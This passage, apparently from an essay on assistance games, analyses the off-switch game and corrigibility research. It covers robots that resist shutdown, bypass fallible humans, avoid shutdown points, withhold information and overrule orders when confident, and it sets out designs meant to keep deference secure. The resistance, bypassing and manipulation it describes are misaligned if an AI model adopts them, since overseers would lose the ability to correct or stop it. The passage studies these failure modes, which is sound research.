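When there is more than one plan to choose from, the difference is easier to find, because one can check whether a system predicts the human's action or chooses it as part of a plan. AssistanceZero predicts it, while the coupled planner and the Imagined We hunters choose an action for every player and then carry out their own. Changing the forecast of the human's action while keeping the payoffs fixed can also change what a best-responding system does, but it can't change what the coupled planner does, since that planner uses no forecast.

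This check works only while the system is searching. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran AssistanceZero without search, letting the trained network pick each action directly, and it completed about the same share of the house, 80.2 per cent. That version no longer compares actions by looking ahead. A network trained to imitate a joint planner could work in the same way, so one has to examine AssistanceZero's training to see that it learned to best-respond.

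A system that explicitly searches for the best joint plan still meets only part of Gold and Sugden's schema. The coupled planner, like the coordinator, lacks the premise that both players identify with the group. The Imagined We model comes closer, since each hunter reasons about what "we" intend and expects the others to do their parts. But its designers assumed the hunters would cooperate, and did not have them work out whether their partners identified with the group. Such a hunter can count as a team reasoner in Gold's loose sense of "reasoning", with its designers supplying the premise about identification.

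An assistant can compute a best response without maximizing the human's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the human's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can influence what happens later, without ever estimating what she wants. Like AssistanceZero, it computes only its own actions, but it has a different objective.

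An assistant can be judged by a joint standard even when its calculation isn't joint, as in the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study.

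## Why the robot lets the human switch it off

The assistants in those experiments couldn't stop anyone from switching them off. A more capable assistant might be able to, and almost any goal would give it a reason to do so, since a robot that is off can't fetch coffee or do anything else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot can have a reason not to disable its off switch if it is unsure what the human wants and expects her to choose well.

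### A proposal and a veto

The off-switch game is an assistance game about a single action. Here the reward parameter is simply the action's value to the human, $U$, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The common payoffs are:

| | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
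|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | $U$ |
| Robot acts at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of its other two choices:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human lets the action go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting for her yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Acting yields $U$ and switching off yields 0, so neither can beat waiting, whatever $U$ is. The paper's main theorem is that if the human is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

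Suppose the robot's action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.8. The difference of 0.4 is the expected harm she prevents. If the robot were 98 per cent sure that the action was good, waiting would still be better, but only slightly, with an average of 0.98 compared with 0.94. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

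The robot gains from waiting only because her decision depends on $U$. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would have an expected value of 0.2, and the robot would do better to act and get 0.4. It likewise has no incentive to leave itself exposed to lightning, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields

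$$0.8(1-\varepsilon)-0.4\,\varepsilon=0.8-1.2\,\varepsilon,$$

so the robot should wait only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3. If it is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting yields $0.98-1.02\,\varepsilon$, and the limit falls to about 0.04. The surer the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always a bad thing. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red switch.

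They also derive a formula for a human who is less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how fast her probability of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the gain from her decisions depending on $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

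More uncertainty isn't always better, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is bad at working out which actions are worth proposing. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy hint about $U$, the average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced the payoff more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and the pattern of mistakes. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. In the example above, let $a$ be the probability that she blocks the action if it is good and $b$ the probability that she allows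 it if it is bad. The robot should then wait if

$$0.8\,a\le 0.4\,(1-b),$$

that is, if the benefit she would block is no greater than the harm she would prevent. If she never allows a bad action, the robot will wait even if she blocks up to half of the good ones. If she never blocks a good action, it has no reason to bypass her, however many bad ones she allows. So when the robot expects its action to do more good than harm, it has no objection to someone who approves everything. It has a reason to bypass only people who refuse too often. Wängberg and colleagues don't draw this consequence, but it follows from their formula, and it is an awkward one for a theory of human oversight.

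They model a human who errs as a rational player who has, with some probability, the opposite utility function, and they call the game non-cooperative because the robot and the human may disagree about what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is counterintuitive to treat an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. With two options, making a mistake is the same as picking the worse one, so both descriptions give the same correct results. But only the description of her as someone who makes mistakes lets her count as the robot's teammate, because a member of a team can't want the opposite of what the team wants.

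In the version that Benavoli and colleagues propose, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot infers her tastes from these choices. It can then adopt a new recipe, keep the existing one, or let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she sometimes confuses recipes that are about equally good, and prove that the robot will then let her decide only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that relied on a single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never let her decide, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

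Their model can also include a penalty for asking. With this penalty, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. In the example above, asking a rational human is worthwhile if the penalty is at most 0.4, or at most 0.04 if the robot is 98 per cent sure.

### Information, or her part of the plan

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the robot's incentive by analogy with a theorem about information. Someone who can learn something for free before making a decision can expect to do at least as well as someone who decides at once. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive. This explanation suits the individual reading, because it treats her decision as evidence that helps the robot maximize her reward. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation has a limit, since a robot that could get the same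 information elsewhere might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

A team reasoner would compare joint plans. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they are worth:

| Robot | Human, if the robot waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Allows the action only if it is good | 0.8 |
| Waits | Always allows it | 0.4 |
| Waits | Always presses the switch | 0 |
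| Waits | Allows it only if it is bad | −0.4 |
| Acts at once | Has no decision to make | 0.4 |
| Switches itself off | Has no decision to make | 0 |

In the best plan, the robot waits and the human presses the switch if the action is bad, so the robot should wait under either reading. The two readings also imply the same act when the human makes mistakes, because a team reasoner who allows for unreliable partners, as Bacharach's does, would stop waiting at the same value of $\varepsilon$ as an individual reasoner.

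The game also has a worse equilibrium. If the human would press the switch at random, the robot's best response is to act at once, and she can't gain by changing her rule because she never gets to use it. But an individual reasoner can dismiss this equilibrium more easily than (low, low) in Hi-Lo. She decides only after the robot has waited, and she knows $U$, so a robot that believes she is rational can predict her decision without knowing what she expects of it. The players therefore don't need team reasoning in the basic off-switch game.

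Neither reading requires the robot to carry out the human's decision just because it is hers. Suppose the robot is 98 per cent sure that the action is good and thinks she makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.929 and acting without asking has one of 0.94, so an individual maximizer acts. A team reasoner with the same beliefs also acts, because the best plan now leaves the decision to the robot. It bypasses her even though it still counts her as a party to the plan.

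### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when she doesn't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and the robot has code that might do it. The code works on only one of two versions of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the robot knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both players the following payoffs:

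| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always asks, the best the human can do is refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan is for the robot to run legacy code without asking and ask about modern code. She follows the same rule when asked, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So the best plan can require the robot to act without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational and they share a payoff.

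Under this plan, she can also infer from the robot's question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication, which brings back the problem of choosing a signalling code. Suppose the robot asked only about legacy code and ran modern code without asking. She would then agree if she had version 1.0 and refuse if she had version 2.0, and they would get 0.75 on average. Neither could do better by changing alone. For example, if the robot asked about modern code, she would take it for legacy code and agree to run it on version 1.0, and the expected payoff would be −2.5 instead of 0.

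Assuming the human is rational rules out the bad equilibrium in the basic game but not here, because her best response when the robot asks depends on what asking means. A team reasoner would choose the plan worth 1.75. An individual maximizer would choose it too if it expected her to ignore what asking implied, but if the two had settled into the worse code, it would have no reason to change its plan. Garber and colleagues consider only the best joint plans and best responses to a human who ignores the robot's choice, so they don't discuss this equilibrium.

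They prove that the robot can always wait if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. One might expect that telling her more would always make the robot wait more, but it can have the opposite effect. In another version of the example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
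| She has version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| She has version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the robot to ask every time. She agrees only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run type A without asking and to ask about type B, which she refuses only if she has version 1.0. The average payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the robot still asked every time. Asking only about type B lets her block the one disastrous combination, type B on version 1.0, while type A still runs on version 1.0, where it is mildly useful.

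Giving the robot less information or letting it send the human more messages can also make it wait less. In some games, a single extra message changes the best plan from one where the robot always waits to one where it almost never does. The result becomes simple again only when one player can tell the other everything it has seen, because the other can then make every decision.

Better information for either player never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, even when it makes the robot wait less. Garber and colleagues argue that waiting less can still be a problem, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. A robot that bypasses her to raise the payoff may then do something she would have wanted to stop.

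### What the robot lets her see

A robot can also leave the switch working and influence the human's decision by controlling what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even a robot with exactly the right goal may do this. They count an action as interference if it gives her less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

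In one example, the human wants to install some software and looks at a list of available versions. The robot knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her. The best it can do is hide the incompatible ones and let her pick from the rest. Each omission by itself takes information away. But if she knows the robot's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one, because every version on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan in which the robot's policy as a whole doesn't reduce her information in this sense. If the robot can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything. They add that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

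Other cases are harder to defend. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the robot wants to know for later whether she prefers machines with graphics processors. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks, which is informative if she simply chooses what she likes best. The robot wouldn't need to interfere if she used a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't, but Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that people would do this. A robot that best-responds to an ordinary user would therefore have a reason to mislead her about her options, whereas a team reasoner would also have to consider the plan in which she uses the code. Neither robot needs to mislead her if she can just tell it what she prefers.

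The robot may also withhold information because the human makes mistakes. In one example, she chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The robot can show her a short summary, which identifies the better setting, or the full manual, which also gives its value. In the model, she is more likely to make a mistake when the options are close in value. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and rarely gets it wrong. With the manual, she often gets it wrong when the difference is only 1. If her rationality is set to 1, she can expect 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the robot shows her the summary.

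Emmons and colleagues don't apply these results to off switches, but the results are relevant to how well a robot's waiting works as a safeguard. A person deciding whether to stop a robot has to rely on what she can see, and in these examples the robot influences what she sees in order to benefit her. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because she can still form accurate probabilities if she knows the robot's policy, though a real user often wouldn't know it.

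### Why off-switching is not guaranteed

Russell presents the off-switch theorem as an important step towards provably beneficial AI. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the theorem depends on assumptions too strong to support such a guarantee.

One of his objections is that a robot might not value learning what the human wants. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. A robot may also reasonably doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

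This objection has less force when the human's decision takes effect automatically. A robot that waits for a rational human then gets at least as much as it would by acting, whatever $U$ is, so even a very cautious robot should be willing to wait, and it doesn't have to update its beliefs. The objection does apply if the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself. Neth also draws this distinction.

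His other objection is that her answer may be misleading. She might lie, deceive herself or have strategic reasons to hide what she wants, or the robot might mishear her. He adapts Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot does better to book without asking.

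Having the robot ask and then decide for itself wouldn't help. The robot that is 98 per cent sure its action is good, and thinks the human makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, would act even if she refused. After her refusal, it would still think the action is good with probability 0.72 and that acting is worth 0.16 on average.

Neth accepts that it is reasonable for a robot with these beliefs not to defer if its prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to make robots safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with a strange prior might be confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carry it out without asking. Neth adds that even one such failure could be irreversible, and that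 misleading signals seem too common for anyone to be confident that these failures would be rare.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may bypass a fallible human, so this part of Neth's argument is consistent with their results. But it shows that the theorem guarantees little in practice, because a small rate of human error is enough to remove a very confident robot's incentive to wait. This is true on both the team reading and the individual one.

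Some designs avoid this dependence by not deriving deference from the payoff alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes that a shutdown instruction have "lexical priority" over the robot's task. The robot considers the task only when choosing among options that comply with the instruction, so no amount of confidence in the task can outweigh the instruction. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks deference and keeping the switch accessible above the task reward, and proves that the resulting robot is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. An individual or a team could adopt such a ranking, but it would have to be part of their goal, because it doesn't follow from the human's reward under either individual or team reasoning.

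## Correction when the robot is sure or mistaken

A robot that waits only because it might learn something from the human has no reason to wait once it is sure enough of what she wants. This does no harm if the robot is right. But a robot can be sure and still be mistaken, and people want an off switch mainly for its mistakes.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Such a system has to do at least four things:

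- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers;
- repair safety measures such as an off switch if they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

The designers decide what counts as a correction, so a robot that accepts only the corrections it agrees with is not corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons why an AI's goal might need changing. The designers may have specified it wrongly, the AI may have learned a different goal from good examples, or the designers may have changed their minds. The AI could be certain of its goal in all three cases.

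Soares and colleagues study the problem through a shutdown button. The robot should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. A reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 10 from continuing to run. If the reward for shutting down is 4, the robot has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is 15, the robot has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. An approach called utility indifference removes both incentives by setting the reward for shutting down to exactly 10.

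They also warned, a year before the first paper on assistance games, that uncertainty about the goal would not be enough to make a system accept correction. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it would have a reason to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

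### When there is nothing left to learn

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this warning into a general argument. In its example, a machine believes that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first is wrong and the other two are now equally likely.

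Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine would earn 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. People know which is right but are less capable, so they would earn 7 without the machine. If the machine guesses, it can expect 5, so it does better to shut down and leave the matter to them. But it could also avoid shutdown, find out from people which function is right, and then pursue it. This earns 10 minus whatever is lost in finding out, so the machine should resist shutdown if that loss is below 3.

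Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer. Some doubt may remain, but if no observation could resolve it, the robot does what is best on average. If it can foresee reaching this point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show obedience declining in this way in a simpler setting. In each round, a human orders an action, sometimes the wrong one. The robot estimates what she wants from all her orders so far, then decides whether to obey the latest. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it expects compared with a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. As its estimate approaches the truth, it follows her orders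 only when they are best, so if she gives the best order 80 per cent of the time, its obedience falls towards 80 per cent.

An obedient robot therefore does nothing to prevent the losses from the human's own mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more an independent robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence. All this assumes the robot's model of what she might want is correct.

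### Russell's replies

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. Russell's first reply relies on the off-switch theorem. He treats continuing to run and observe as an action that the robot can propose. Unless the robot is certain that the human will agree, it should let her decide, because she may know of some harm, for example that the robot is blocking a railway line. Russell asks what the problem is if continuing is guaranteed to be harmless.

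This reply works if the robot trusts the human's judgement about whether it should continue. In the example above, a rational person who knew that the robot would soon earn 10 would not shut it down to get 7. If the human presses the button anyway, either she has made a mistake or continuing is worse than the robot thinks. A robot that considers the second explanation possible can treat the press as evidence for it, but one that considers only the two remaining utility functions has to conclude that she is mistaken.

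Russell's second reply to this case is that the argument assumes a machine that is certain of something very bad, which could happen only if its designers gave every better hypothesis a probability of zero. If they left out the true utility function but included one that gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what the true one would, people would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would settle on something far from human values. He says a perfect rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting, but if the programmers left out one line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

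So the disagreement is mostly about how likely designers are to leave out the truth and everything close to it. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every rule would fail so badly, and Russell gives no way to check that a rule comes within 0.1 per cent. Listing the possibilities seems manageable for a robot that has to identify a recipe, but it is much harder for one that looks after a person's whole life. The standard assistance game already excludes the possibility that the person has no complete reward function.

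### Six versions of a faulty robot

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes what happens when none of the robot's hypotheses is true. In its example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the robot decides.

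One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at $2+52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends and however well it has learned $\theta$. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games. Even if every other game earned 2, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds a point at which she can order a shutdown before the loss occurs, with a value of 0 for being off. The result depends on the robot's design and on whether it can avoid the point where the order works:

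| Robot's design and options | What a faulty robot does | Can she get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down only if it judges that best | Ignores the order | No |
| Hard-coded to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes |
| Hard-coded, but can avoid the shutdown point | Avoids it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound robot also does | No, the average is 0 |
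| As above, with utility indifference; avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, with utility indifference; avoidance pays a little | Avoids the shutdown point | No |

Where she can succeed, one strategy is to recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown. Robots without the fault then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or slightly raises the reward, and a robot might well find some use for the switch's parts. Carey considers keeping the robot exactly indifferent, but its choice would then often be undefined. If the human broke every tie, the robot would defer wherever shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

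Carey chose these numbers to make the failure serious, not to estimate how often it would happen. But the cases show how much the off-switch theorem depends on the robot having correct beliefs about what the human wants. A wrong model of her behaviour can also do damage. In the block game, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape could not rise above a certain level, whatever she did.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features the human cared about obeyed her too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still had an advantage over a robot that always obeyed. A model that is too complicated is therefore safer than one that is too simple. Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect some errors in its model.

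The test uses a robot that adopts whichever goal makes the human's orders most probable. Such a robot will obey her first order if any goal it can represent would make that order the best one. The researchers have it obey for ten rounds and check, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With this test, robots whose models lacked features did better, and the others did as well as before.

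Carey objects that the test assumes the rest of the system works. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the human repeatedly orders the good one, the robot predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore the human's shutdown orders permanently. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. The robot would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even when the robot's reward function is wrong.

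### Whether a teammate would yield

A team reasoner with Carey's sign error would do no better. It would rank joint plans by the wrong payoff, and under the plan it ranked highest, it would take the risky action whatever the human recommended. A team member who is confident about the team's goal has the same reason as an individual to overrule a partner who seems to be making a mistake.

Simple team reasoning no longer applies when the human reaches for the off switch. Gold and Sugden's schema requires common knowledge that one plan is best, and her attempt to stop the robot is evidence that they lack it. The robot can no longer use the schema to justify carrying on, but the schema gives it no reason to stop either. A circumspect team reasoner of Bacharach's kind might not hesitate, since it allows for members who fail to do their part and could count her as one of them.

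Team reasoning does not put the human in charge either. Hakli suggests that it may sometimes be better for robots to lead and humans to follow, because robots may calculate the best joint action faster and people may be better at recognizing intentions. In a search for a missing person, for example, a robot could set off round one side of an obstacle and rely on its human partner to take the other. Hakli is discussing efficiency, not who should prevail in a disagreement. Still, a team that assigns roles by ability would presumably leave more decisions to the robot as it improved.

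### The last word and the shared plan

Designers could keep the robot correctable by giving the human the role of making final decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to prevent the employer from firing him. A good employee may argue with a manager but accepts that the manager can end the project.

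In the off-switch game, team reasoning gives the human this role only while the robot expects to gain by waiting for her. To make the role secure, a designer could restrict the plans that the robot considers:

$$\max_{(\pi^H,\pi^R)\in C}J(\pi^H,\pi^R),$$

where $C$ contains only the joint policies in which the robot stops when she tells it to. The robot can reason as a team member within $C$, but an individual could equally well choose its best response from the policies that comply. The role is therefore compatible with both readings and follows from neither.

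Hakli's account of commitment offers another possible safeguard. He builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention, unlike a mere desire, rules out conflicting actions, and that people don't normally reconsider it without a special reason. In a group, the members are also committed to one another. Each can make small changes to her own part, but only the group can reconsider the plan. A member who discovers a better plan that would affect the others has to tell them and wait until the group has had a chance to evaluate it.

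If a human and a robot with this kind of commitment had adopted a plan that included stopping on request, the robot would stop when asked, however sure it was that stopping was a mistake. It could propose changing the plan but couldn't change it alone. Gold and Sugden's schema doesn't include this commitment, because it covers choosing a plan but not keeping to it. Tuomela's we-mode does, because it treats collective commitment as part of what it means to act as a group member.

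However, the commitment also binds the human. If the plan has no provision for stopping and she changes her mind halfway, she is the one who departs from it, and the robot could insist that only the group may reconsider. The commitment therefore protects her final say only if the plan already gives her the right to stop it. Hakli's robot that merely simulates a group poses a further difficulty, because its "group" reconsiders the plan inside the robot's own program, without her taking part.

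### Asking because of doubt, and asking regardless

Adding a second robot does not remove the dependence on uncertainty. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let each of two robots choose action α, choose action β, or ask a human to choose for it. They call the game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both robots to ask. In one example, everyone shares a payoff, but the robots don't know which of two games they are playing:

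| First robot, second robot | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α, α | 3 | 3 |
| α, β | 4 | 1 |
| β, α | 1 | 4 |
| β, β | 2 | 2 |

The human knows which game it is, but she sometimes makes the worst available choice instead of the best. If the two games are equally likely, one can calculate that each robot does best to ask, whatever the other does, as long as she chooses correctly more than two thirds of the time. If the robots are 90 per cent sure it is Game 1, both will ask only if she chooses correctly more than about 95 per cent of the time. Designers could use such calculations to keep robots within what Dable-Heath and colleagues call a corrigible zone, but the zone shrinks as the robots become surer. The human follows a fixed rule, so the example doesn't test whether she and the robots can reason as a team.

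Nayebi avoids the dependence by giving deference a value of its own. The robot has five objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision. Waiting scores 1, while acting without her or switching itself off scores −1.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
5. Do the task well.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Let $B$ be the largest amount of task reward that it can gain or lose. One condition of Nayebi's theorem is

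$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

Suppose the weights are 100, 60, 50, 45 and 1, and the task reward lies between −10 and 10. The right-hand side is then 82.5, so the condition holds. The robot gains 200 points on the first objective by waiting instead of acting. Acting could gain it at most 100 points on truthfulness, 45 on avoiding irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 165. The robot therefore waits even if it is certain that its action is good and that she will refuse.

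The theorem shows that if the weights are far enough apart, the best policy in a single round is to wait, preserve the switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and pursue the task within those limits. This holds regardless of how rational the human is or what each player knows, so learning more about her goal does not weaken the robot's deference. The scoring also avoids the problem in Carey's fourth case, where even sound robots shut down to collect a reward, because here the robot loses points for switching itself off. A sign error in the task reward could not outweigh deference, since $B$ limits how much the task can count. The same error in the first objective would be disastrous, but that objective gives designers much less to get right than a description of everything the human wants.

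A one-round game cannot cover machines that the robot builds. Another theorem by Nayebi covers games with many rounds and robots that create other robots. It bounds the probability of a violation when the robot makes only small errors in learning its objectives and in planning.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible robot can still do harm on average. To rule this out, he uses conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must be vigilant, which means she switches the robot off whenever her information implies that this would be better than letting it act. Switching it off at the start must also do no harm on average. Under these conditions, the expected task reward is not negative. But vigilance is a demanding assumption, because the person may be tired or in a hurry.

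The design also has the full disadvantage of obedience that Milli and colleagues describe, since the robot waits even for someone who usually decides badly. It also changes the game, because the robot now values asking the human as well as doing the task. If she cares only about the task, their payoffs differ. They share a payoff again, and could pursue it as a team, if she values being asked as much as the robot does.

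### Rules for deployed models

Developers are also starting to put human control into written rules for their models. One example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* from September 2026, a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of models from 2027 and to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

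If a code of this kind required a model to stop whenever people asked, people would make the final decision because of their role. A model that followed the rule would stop even if it was sure that stopping was a mistake, much as Nayebi's robot waits even when it is certain. But the rule has this effect only if training gets the model to follow it.
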